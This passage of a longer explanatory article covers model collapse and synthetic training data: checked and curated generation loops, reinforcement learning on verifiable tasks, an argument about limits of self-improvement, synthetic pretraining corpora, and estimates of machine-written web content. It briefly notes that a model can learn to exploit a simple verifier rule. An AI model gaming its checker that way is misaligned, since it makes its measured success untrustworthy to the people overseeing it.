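Even the longer loops run for only six to nine generations in the experiments that report the most detail. Shumailov and colleagues note that their proofs mostly concern an unlimited number of generations, and that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few. This gap between the experiments and the proofs is a serious problem for testing the theorems. It matters less for forecasting AI progress over the next few years, because a developer that trains a large model from scratch once a year would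 need most of a decade to reach the ninth generation.

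## Experiments in which generated data is checked before training

Developers who deliberately generate training data rarely use all of it. They can discard incorrect arithmetic and code that crashes before training the next model. Researchers call whatever makes this selection a verifier, which can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person or another model. Selection changes the loop of training models on generated data because a good verifier adds information that the generator lacks.

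### What a checker adds

A model can often produce a good answer without being able to identify it. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices (five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the truth. When the transformer chose the most likely token at every step, it was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the one it ranked highest was right for only 19.2%.

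Suppose a model attempts 1,000 maths problems and gets 30% of them right. A checker keeps 90% of the right answers and mistakenly keeps 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so the kept set is 79% correct. In general,

odds after checking = odds before × (share of right answers kept ÷ share of wrong answers kept)

Here the odds go from 3 to 7 up to 27 to 7.

| What the checker keeps | Answers left from 1,000 | Share that are right |
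|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 30% |
| 90% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 620 | 44% |
| 50% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones | 220 | 68% |
| 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones | 340 | 79% |
| 90% of right answers, 1% of wrong ones | 277 | 97% |
| All right answers, no wrong ones | 300 | 100% |

A checker that rejects half the correct answers produces a cleaner training set than one that accepts half the wrong ones. The lost answers are usually easy to replace because the model can generate more.

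How much another round of checking helps depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random or repeated. Suppose the next model reproduces the kept set exactly, so that 79% of its answers are right. If the checker's mistakes are random, the odds that a kept answer is right improve ninefold again, and the new kept set is 97% correct. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, all 70 pass again and accuracy stays at 79%, because the model has learned to make exactly the mistakes that the checker misses.

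An average solve rate of 30% can hide large differences between problems. Suppose the model solves 58% of the 500 easy problems and 2% of the 500 hard ones. If a checker keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 93% of the kept answers to easy problems are right, but only 16% of the kept answers to hard problems are (9 right and 49 wrong). A perfect checker would remove all the wrong answers, but it would keep 290 easy solutions and only 10 hard ones, so hard problems would drop from half of the set to 3%.

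More attempts can recover some of the hard problems. With 50 attempts at each, the model has a 64% chance of solving it at least once, and a perfect checker would identify the correct solution. The 90/10 checker would also accept about five wrong answers per hard problem.

### How good the checker has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out how much error a loop can tolerate when there are only two possible labels, as in the café's choice between a hot cup and a cold one. Let p be the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the checker keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. With unlimited synthetic data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

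p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The formula says that right labels must outnumber wrong ones after checking, or (1 − p)φ > pψ. Without any checking, p* is 50%. With the 90/10 checker it is 90%.

More data is not always better when the checker is imperfect. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with a fairly weak checker, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more. A consistent bias in the checker would explain this, since extra data does not remove it.

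Another experiment on the eigenvalue task compared checkers of varying quality by training new transformers from scratch on between one million and ten million of the first transformer's answers. Without checking, even ten million answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a worse model than the one that generated them. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. Noisy checkers, which kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones, gave results in between.

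With ten million answers, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65. At that value, these checkers let through slightly more than half of the wrong answers. If the generator was right 20% of the time, only about a third of the kept answers were correct. Feng and colleagues write that 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but an accuracy of 20% implies an error rate of 80%. The two-label theorem is probably too strict for this task, because wrong eigenvalues can fall on either side of the true value, some of them close to it, whereas wrong labels for a cup all err in the same direction.

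In their other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on one-eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and they trained new copies of Llama on selected summaries. The score was Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the professional one.

When the training sets were the same size, a model trained on randomly chosen generated summaries was worse than the generator. With larger random sets, it was nearly as good. Models trained on the generated summaries that best matched the human ones were better than the generator every time, and training on the best eighth even gave a better model than training on all the human summaries. But this check requires a human summary for every article, which developers using synthetic data are trying to do without.

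The remaining checkers needed no human summaries. One was a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator. It kept the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, but training on them worked only about as well as training on a random selection. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries in the same way, the model trained on the selected summaries did better than the original, so a model that writes better summaries is not necessarily better at selecting them.

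Feng and colleagues point out that self-selection drew on new information from the larger pool of articles, even though the model had written all the summaries. They also suggest that the model favoured examples that were easy to learn. That may raise the average score while making the model worse on rare cases.

### When people do the choosing

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when models train repeatedly on generated data that users have selected. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains pictures chosen this way.

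They give every output x a reward r(x), which stands for how much people like it. Out of K options, a person picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r. If K is very large, the next model learns

new probability = old probability × e^r ÷ (average of e^r)

Suppose someone at the café chooses which invented receipts to keep, and favors hot chocolate enough to double its odds each round. Hot chocolate starts at 9% of orders, or odds of 9 to 91. Ten rounds multiply those odds by 1,024, which raises its share to 99%. Coffee and tea nearly disappear, even though every discarded receipt was a plausible order.

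Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected reward keeps rising towards its maximum while its variance goes to zero. Outputs that people like equally well keep their original proportions. If the sorter liked iced rooibos as much as hot chocolate, the ratio between them would stay at 1 to 90, at least until chance removed the rooibos. The amount of variety that survives therefore depends on who chooses the outputs and how selective they are.

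In an experiment with small photographs from CIFAR-10, a model generated 50,000 images per round, and an image classifier, standing in for a person, was used to select 2,500 to keep. When selection favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When selection favoured images that the classifier could label with confidence, whatever the subject, the ten subjects still became increasingly unequal in number, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

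Including real data in the training mixture limited the model's drift. When curated images made up a third of the mixture, the subjects stayed in roughly equal proportions, while the classifier's confidence rose for a while and then levelled off. The proof gives a fixed limit on how far the model can move from the real data if the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of pictures people choose among, so the threshold is a quarter when they choose among four. The experiment suggests this condition is stricter than necessary.

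The people who choose may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of another image dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, that most of its raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In maths and programming, software can check a language model's output. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the software marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own output after it has been checked.

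Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of curation, each choosing among very many options, have the same result as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. That method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the equivalent penalty in curation shrinks as 1/t.

This kind of training can produce large gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained this way without first being trained on worked human solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked output normally stays at its original level at best.

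It is less clear whether such a model can solve new kinds of problems or just more reliably solves those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the original model solves 20 problems 90% of the time, 60 problems 5% of the time, and the other 20 never. After training, it solves 50 problems 95% of the time and never solves the rest.

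| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 80% |
| After training | 48% | 50% |

Users would prefer the trained model, but it has lost 30 problems that the original could solve with patience.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Across several model families, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the models better at finding solutions they already had. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems the models could solve, presumably because the teacher provided new solutions.

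Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep its output varied. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original had been weak, but on some maths tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank. So narrowing is common but apparently depends on how the developer trains the model.

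One reason for narrowing is that most checkers test only the answer. If a problem has a common method and a rare one, and both are correct, the checker passes both, but the rare one can still disappear by chance. This also limits the next round, because a checker can only select solutions that the model still sometimes writes.

### The argument that self-training must degenerate

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that a system that learns increasingly from itself must end in collapse. His target is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. He describes the data in round t as

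data = α_t × (outside signal) + (1 − α_t) × (latest model's output)

Each model fits a finite sample of this mixture as closely as it can. The last premise is that α_t goes to zero, which Zenil considers implicit in the idea of a fully autonomous system. Under these premises, variety shrinks and the average drifts.

He also argues from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output cannot contain more information about the real data than its predecessor did. This is correct, but it leaves out what a model can gain by calculation. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A program can play much better chess by working out better moves, without gaining any information about the rules.

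Zenil's result depends on two conditions: the share of real data falls towards zero, and each round discards the older data. His formula meets the second condition because it mixes real data only with the latest model's output. It therefore does not cover the café that kept all its old muffin weights, where the real share also fell towards zero but the error stayed bounded.

Zenil defines outside signal broadly. It includes feedback from an environment, simulator results and answers that an external verifier has approved, as long as the model's current distribution does not determine what is correct. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, receives outside signal because the rules decide who won. A language model whose proofs go through a proof checker also receives it. The theorem therefore does not apply to the self-training loops that have worked best.

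The weakest part of Zenil's argument is the step from "autonomous" to "without outside signal". A system that writes code, runs it and learns from the crashes needs no human help, but it still receives an outside signal, because it doesn't decide whether the code crashes. It would meet Zenil's premise only if it gradually stopped using the results.

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* says that models degenerate whenever outside input is reduced. This is a stronger claim than Zenil makes, who proves that an ideal model converges to the real distribution if it receives any constant share of outside signal. One reader objected in the comments that nobody trains a model only on its own output, because developers select their data carefully.

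Zenil argues that verifiers support self-improvement only if they are perfect, and that no perfect verifier exists for language or the physical world. He adds that a learned verifier will itself collapse, and that a model will learn to exploit a simple rule used as a verifier. The demand for perfection is too strong, since Feng and colleagues got better models using verifiers that accepted many wrong answers. A learned verifier also should not decay if nobody retrains it on the loop's output. But exploitation is a real danger, and a fixed verifier is in some ways easier to exploit.

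Zenil makes a more modest claim in a later revision, which is that a proposed law or design must survive a test whose outcome the model's own beliefs do not determine. If a system selects its own training data and checks it against independent evidence, Zenil counts the selecting and checking as part of the learning system. This seems right, so people who credit the improvement to the language model alone overlook the checker's contribution.

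Some checkers are more independent of the model that generated the data than others. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic. A test suite is independent if a programmer wrote it, but if the model wrote both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A web search can correct a wrong date, though some of the pages it finds may be synthetic. Experiments are slow, but they add the most new information, because a chemical reaction can have a result that isn't in any training data.

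A neural network checker depends on the examples it learned from. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for simple distributions. People or a program label some early samples as good or bad, and the filter learns to select data that pulls later estimates back towards the estimate from the good samples. Any labelling errors therefore affect that target. Han and colleagues say the method prevents collapse without larger samples in later rounds, but their theorem assumes that sampling noise fades to zero, which normally requires larger samples.

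### Where checking is weak

No program can check whether a short story is good. Developers can ask people to rate stories, or train a model to imitate the ratings, but repeated training then shifts the output towards the raters' taste, as it did with hot chocolate. Scoring a news summary by how many words it shares with a human-written one is also unreliable, because the summary can match most of the words and still name the wrong city.

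Rare facts are also hard to check. A checker trained on the same web text as the generator has had many examples of common facts but very few of rare ones, so it may reject true statements because they were rare in its training data. Suppose it keeps 90% of common truths, 30% of rare truths and no falsehoods. If rare facts start as 1% of the true statements, their share falls to about 0.34% after one round and 0.004% after five, even though every statement kept is true.

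Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 maths problems, two independent checkers that each keep 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would together keep 243 right answers and 7 wrong ones, making the set 97% correct. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the set stays 79% correct. Two language models that learned from much the same text would probably give a result between these, and their agreement is least useful for catching errors that both learned from that text.

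## Synthetic data in large pretraining runs

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gives a language model most of its knowledge. A page about gardening or medieval history can't be checked as reliably as a formal proof. Yet developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens of generated text, and their models have kept improving. This is weaker evidence against the theory of model collapse than it seems, because much of the generated text stays close to real documents.

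### Rephrased pages, new textbooks and unlabelled text

Developers can have a language model rephrase real web pages, for example as encyclopedia entries or lists of questions and answers, so that the facts come from the pages. They can also give the model only a topic and have it write something new, often in the style of a textbook, in which case most of the facts come from the model. Developers also collect machine-written text by accident when they gather web pages that someone wrote with a chatbot and did not label.

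Rephrasing is the safest method for rare material. Suppose a collection of pages about drinks includes only one on iced rooibos. A developer who rephrases every page will get a new version of that one, but a model asked for a chapter on cold drinks may well write about lemonade instead. Rephrasing therefore avoids the chance omissions that removed the café's rare drinks.

Rewriting existing pages with a model can still lose details. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping or garbling a particular fact. The fact survives in 95% of rewrites made from the original page, but if each rewrite is made from the previous one, the chance that it survives ten rounds is about 60% (0.95^10).

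### What happens when developers mix real and synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models to compare rephrased and textbook-style data. The main experiment used about 600 of them, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

The real text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased some of it as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote short textbook chapters on topics from the crawl. The researchers then measured test loss on 15 other collections of English text.

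| Training text | Result compared with raw web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased, one-third web | Similar to the one-third mixture, but slightly worse than it for larger models |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly worse |
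| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage for larger models |

Rephrased text is no better than web text by itself, but a mixture of the two is much better. One possible reason is that they differ from the test text in opposite ways. Suppose a word appears 100 times per million words in the test text, 106 times in web text and 94 times in rephrased text. Either source alone is off by 6. A mixture with one-third rephrased text averages 102, and one with two-thirds averages 98, so both are off by only 2. Kang and colleagues found that every source lacked some words that were common in the test text, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

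The same point helps reconcile these results with the strong model collapse theorem, in which any constant share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error. The theorem assumes that the real training data follow the same rule as the test data, so synthetic data can only pull the model away from that rule. A raw web crawl already matches the test text imperfectly. Kang and colleagues estimated that the loss remaining with unlimited data and an unlimited model would be lower for every mixture than for web text alone. A developer who has already filtered the web carefully would presumably gain less, since some of the benefit may come from cleaning messy pages.

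Kang and colleagues consider the poor textbook results largely consistent with model collapse. A simpler explanation may be that textbooks differ from other kinds of English. A model trained only on human-written textbooks would probably also be bad at predicting those other kinds, but the experiment did not include such a model.

"Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training" reports a search with about 400 more models for the best share of synthetic text, which was roughly 30% for rephrased data. The estimate is coarse because the shares listed for the search jump from 20% to 50%. Text generated by an 8-billion-parameter model was better training data than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web crawl, even though adding it lowered the average loss.

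Their curves predicted the loss of the largest models and longest runs to within half a percent. The projections to 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters go far beyond anything they trained. They also studied only one round of training on synthetic text.

### Phi-4, Nemotron-CC and Kimi K2

Microsoft's Phi models pioneered pretraining on synthetic text written in the style of textbooks. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small model trained on about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text covering 20,000 topics, plus an older dataset of 7 billion tokens. The only non-synthetic data was 6 billion tokens of code in the older dataset.

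Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), 40% of those tokens were synthetic, 15% were rewritten web pages, 15% were ordinary web text, 20% were code (some of it synthetic), and 10% were material such as books and academic papers. The synthetic 40% came from 290 billion unique tokens, each used about 14 times.

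Microsoft checked some of this data by running generated code and taking majority votes among answers. Phi-4 scored higher than its larger teacher model, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6) and competition maths (80.4 against 74.6). The generated data still depended on good real text, as Abdin and colleagues found that minor errors in the source passages could badly damage the synthetic documents derived from them.

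*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA turned 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. About 4.4 trillion tokens were original, and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters produced the other 1.9 trillion by rephrasing pages. It cleaned up low-quality pages and turned the best pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers.

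Su and colleagues trained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each to measure the effect of synthetic data. Rephrasing the low-quality pages raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. In the other comparison, the training data included each of the best pages eight times, and replacing four of the eight copies with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. They trained only one model on each mixture, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Scores fell slightly on a few tests, and they suggest that rephrasing may have introduced false information, but they did not check the rephrased text for accuracy.

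The Mistral model generated text at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. At that temperature, odds of 9 to 1 between two phrasings become 81 to 1, and the top-p limit then removes the rarer phrasing. This loss of variety matters less for rephrasing than for free writing, because much of the variety in NVIDIA's dataset comes from the source pages.

In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared rephrasing training text with repeating it. Its model has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an early version on the same encyclopedic text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through a single rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass through ten different rephrased versions.

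Moonshot compared each rephrased passage with its source to check that the meaning was the same. It rephrased each large collection at most twice, so the test with ten versions involved more rephrasing than usual. In the data section, Moonshot does not give the overall share of synthetic data, and it lists factual accuracy and hallucination as unsolved problems. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026 (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026), so these figures do not describe its current model.

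### Larger synthetic datasets in 2026

According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's language models, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. Trinity Large, the biggest of the models, trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mixture.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, unrelated to Kimi K2, trained by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion of the tokens used in training are synthetic. The synthetic tokens include worked solutions to 250 million maths problems.

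| Source | Total tokens | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (phi-1.5) | 27 billion | About 21 billion |
| Abdin and colleagues (Phi-4) | About 10 trillion, with repeats | At least 5.5 trillion, with repeats |
| Su and colleagues (Nemotron-CC) | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 trillion | No overall figure |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 20 trillion in the mixture | More than 8 trillion generated |
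| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |

The K2-Horizon team warns that synthetic data easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns at the scale of large pretraining runs. It therefore varied many features of each prompt independently, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. It also based some of the text on real documents from an index of 994 million. The team measured variety by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. Its final synthetic data compressed about as much as real web text and code.

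Most of this data went into training unchecked. The team argues that a solution with a wrong answer may still contain thousands of useful tokens, and that a single error such as 2 + 2 = 5 does little harm among many correct steps. As with checkers, though, repeated mistakes are more serious than scattered ones, especially mistakes about a rare fact, because few other pages contain the correct version.

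The best mixture for a small model may also be wrong for a large one. The K2-Horizon team tried three mixtures on models with 1.5 billion parameters and used the results to predict scores at 32 billion. They predicted that the best mixture at the small size would be the worst at the large one, because web text becomes more useful as models grow. Kang and colleagues likewise projected that larger models would tolerate less synthetic data. But the K2-Horizon team predicted a gap of only about two points between the best and worst mixtures, and found that new, varied data mattered more.

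*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus that includes instructions and answers as well as general knowledge. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents, by 11 to 17 points on question-answering tests. The other two had received some extra training in answering questions, but both still scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At this size, a corpus written to teach question answering gives a model a large advantage on question-answering tests. Kang and colleagues found no such advantage for purely synthetic data when they measured how well models predicted ordinary text.

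These accounts come from developers that release their models' weights, and even they vary in how much they reveal. According to the K2-Horizon team, open releases disclose data pipelines less often than any other part of model development. The figures above don't show how much synthetic text OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses in pretraining, or whether it helps their largest models as much as it helps the open-weight ones.

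The developers also have an interest in reporting success. DatologyAI sells data curation, and NVIDIA sells the chips used to generate the data and train the models. A company announcing a new model has little reason to describe the mixtures that failed. Several of these teams did publish unflattering results, and outsiders can test the released models. Finding out how good a model would have been without synthetic data is much harder for them, because they would have to train another one.

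### Rare facts and average scores

Microsoft's own experiments are the clearest warning that models trained on synthetic data may lack rare knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and another on equal parts synthetic data and rewritten web pages. They compared both with an earlier Phi model trained on web and synthetic text.

| Test | Change with synthetic data only | Change with synthetic data and web rewrites |
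|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | +12.1 points | +13.3 points |
| Competition maths (MATH) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −14.8 | −7.7 |
| Average of all eight tests | +1.8 | +3.8 |

A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that removing ordinary web text had improved the model. Models trained only on synthetic data also made up more facts. Training on rewritten pages halved the loss on trivia. This fits the idea that rephrasing preserves facts that a model writing from memory would leave out.

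Microsoft faced the same trade-off when it chose the final data for Phi-4. In shorter trials, a model trained heavily on synthetic data scored 0.8 points higher on average than one trained on a mix of synthetic data and filtered web text, but 9.9 points lower on trivia. Microsoft therefore included knowledge-heavy web pages in the final mixture. Even so, Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6 for its predecessor. Some of that drop may have come from later training, which included examples meant to discourage invented answers.

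Moonshot's results on the same test show that synthetic data can also improve factual recall, at least when it restates the pages that contain the facts. But trivia questions mostly concern things many people have written about, so the test gives little evidence of how synthetic data affects recall of rarer subjects, such as a minority dialect or a village that appears in twenty documents.

Developers may also leave out pages on some subjects before they generate synthetic data. Microsoft selected a small fraction of web pages as high quality and found that its filters favoured science and technology, so it built a separate process to find good pages about subjects such as art and travel. NVIDIA did not rephrase medium-quality pages, which made up more than half of its original web text. If a rare subject appears only on medium-quality pages, rephrasing the best pages reduces that subject's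 share of the training data.

### Unlabelled text and further rounds

Developers can reduce or discard the synthetic text that they made themselves, but they cannot reliably do this with unlabelled text from the web.

The comparisons above do not isolate the effect of unlabelled machine-written text, because both sides may contain it. For example, NVIDIA's 4.4 trillion "real" tokens include pages collected as late as July 2024, more than a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. If a chatbot wrote one of those pages, NVIDIA counted it as real, and a rephrased version of it is second-generation machine text.

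There is also little evidence about deliberately using synthetic data over many rounds. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that produces synthetic data in several rounds and tests it with models of about 400 million parameters. Discarding the earlier synthetic data and training only on the latest round's lowered the result on the main measure by 22%. This agrees with the experiments in which accumulating data worked better than replacing it, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

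Outside of experiments, developers already train models on other models' output. Microsoft reused Phi-4's synthetic data in a 5-trillion-token corpus for a smaller model (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025). The Korean developer SKT generated some of its training data with other developers' open models (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens described in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, which includes a later version of Nemotron-CC.

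Su and colleagues hope that better models will write better data, which will train better models. That could well happen for skills that tests measure. But developers who train on the same dataset also share its omissions, and comparing their models with one another would not reveal them.

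## Observations of the web and of deployed models

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from 10% to 74%, mostly because the studies count different things. Some include pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while others count only new pages. A page with a single AI-written paragraph may count in one study and not in another. Model collapse depends on the share of synthetic text in a training set, which is a different quantity from the share of machine-written web pages.

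### How much of the web is machine-written

The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. The figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that they are not a random subset. News stories, for example, are more likely to be dated than business home pages.

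Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between 2019 and August 2026. Like Pew, they took their pages from Common Crawl, but left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on 24% of the remaining pages by August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. Their growth rates imply that the overall share was about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025.

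AI text is most common on little-known sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. About 12% of pages on the roughly 900 highest-ranked sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked 90% of sites. The share was about 6% on government and university sites and nearly 30% on .com sites. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who samples all pages evenly.

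Studies of new material give higher figures. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English text from the Internet Archive and estimated that 35% of websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles published between 2020 and March 2026. Averaging the detectors' results, it found that AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release, and in about half since early 2025.

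Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presents this plateau as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened. The plateau is well below a 2022 Europol estimate, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

The overall share of AI-written pages can keep rising after the share among new articles levels off. If half of all new pages are AI-written and the old ones stay online, the overall share climbs towards half, but more and more slowly. Visokay and colleagues instead found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. AI use on other pages, such as those of shops and small businesses, may be catching up with its use in articles, or one of the studies may have a bias that changes over time.

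The highest estimate comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025). Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools and was about to release the detector used in the study. The detector found some AI text on 74% of 900,000 new English pages, but classified only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. Law gives no error rates, and counting pages with any AI text makes false positives more likely. If a detector checked 20 passages on each page and wrongly flagged 2% of human passages at random, it would flag a third of entirely human pages. Ahrefs also took one page per site, so a small business counted as much as a national newspaper.

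| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age with significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with AI-written or AI-edited text, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
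| Law | New English pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74% |

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text was making the web less varied. AI websites were 33% more alike in meaning than other websites, but both groups were still very varied, with similarity scores of 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers found no significant increase in factual errors or in uniformity of style. However, the test for errors could easily have missed a modest increase, because fifty people checked only five articles each, or at most about eight articles for each of the 33 months.

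### The claim that 57% of the web is AI-generated

The popular claim that 57% of the web is AI-generated comes from a study of translation, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). Thompson and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences that appeared online in at least two languages, and 57.1% of them belonged to sets covering three or more languages. The calculation excluded sentences without a translation, and only 9.4% of English sentences had one. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

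Even within this collection, 57% is too high an estimate of the machine-made share, because a set of translations normally includes the original sentence. The 820 million sets covering three or more languages contain 3.64 billion sentences. Subtracting one original from each set leaves 2.82 billion, or 44% of the collection.

The study's actual finding is still worrying for less common languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced them. Many of the most widely translated sentences came from low-effort English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money. In some languages, these translations make up a large part of the text online. A model may therefore learn such a language largely from machine output, even if machine output is a small share of the web as a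 whole.

### How detector errors distort the estimates

A detector wrongly flags some human pages and misses some AI pages. The share it flags is

flagged share = (AI share × share of AI pages caught) + (human share × share of human pages wrongly flagged)

Visokay and colleagues measured the false alarms of the detector Open Pangram on crawls from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. In tests on fully AI-generated English text, the detector caught about 72.5%. The table shows what the detector would report with these error rates.

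| Real AI share | Flagged on English-only pages | Flagged on bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| 25% | 21.5% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 50.5% |

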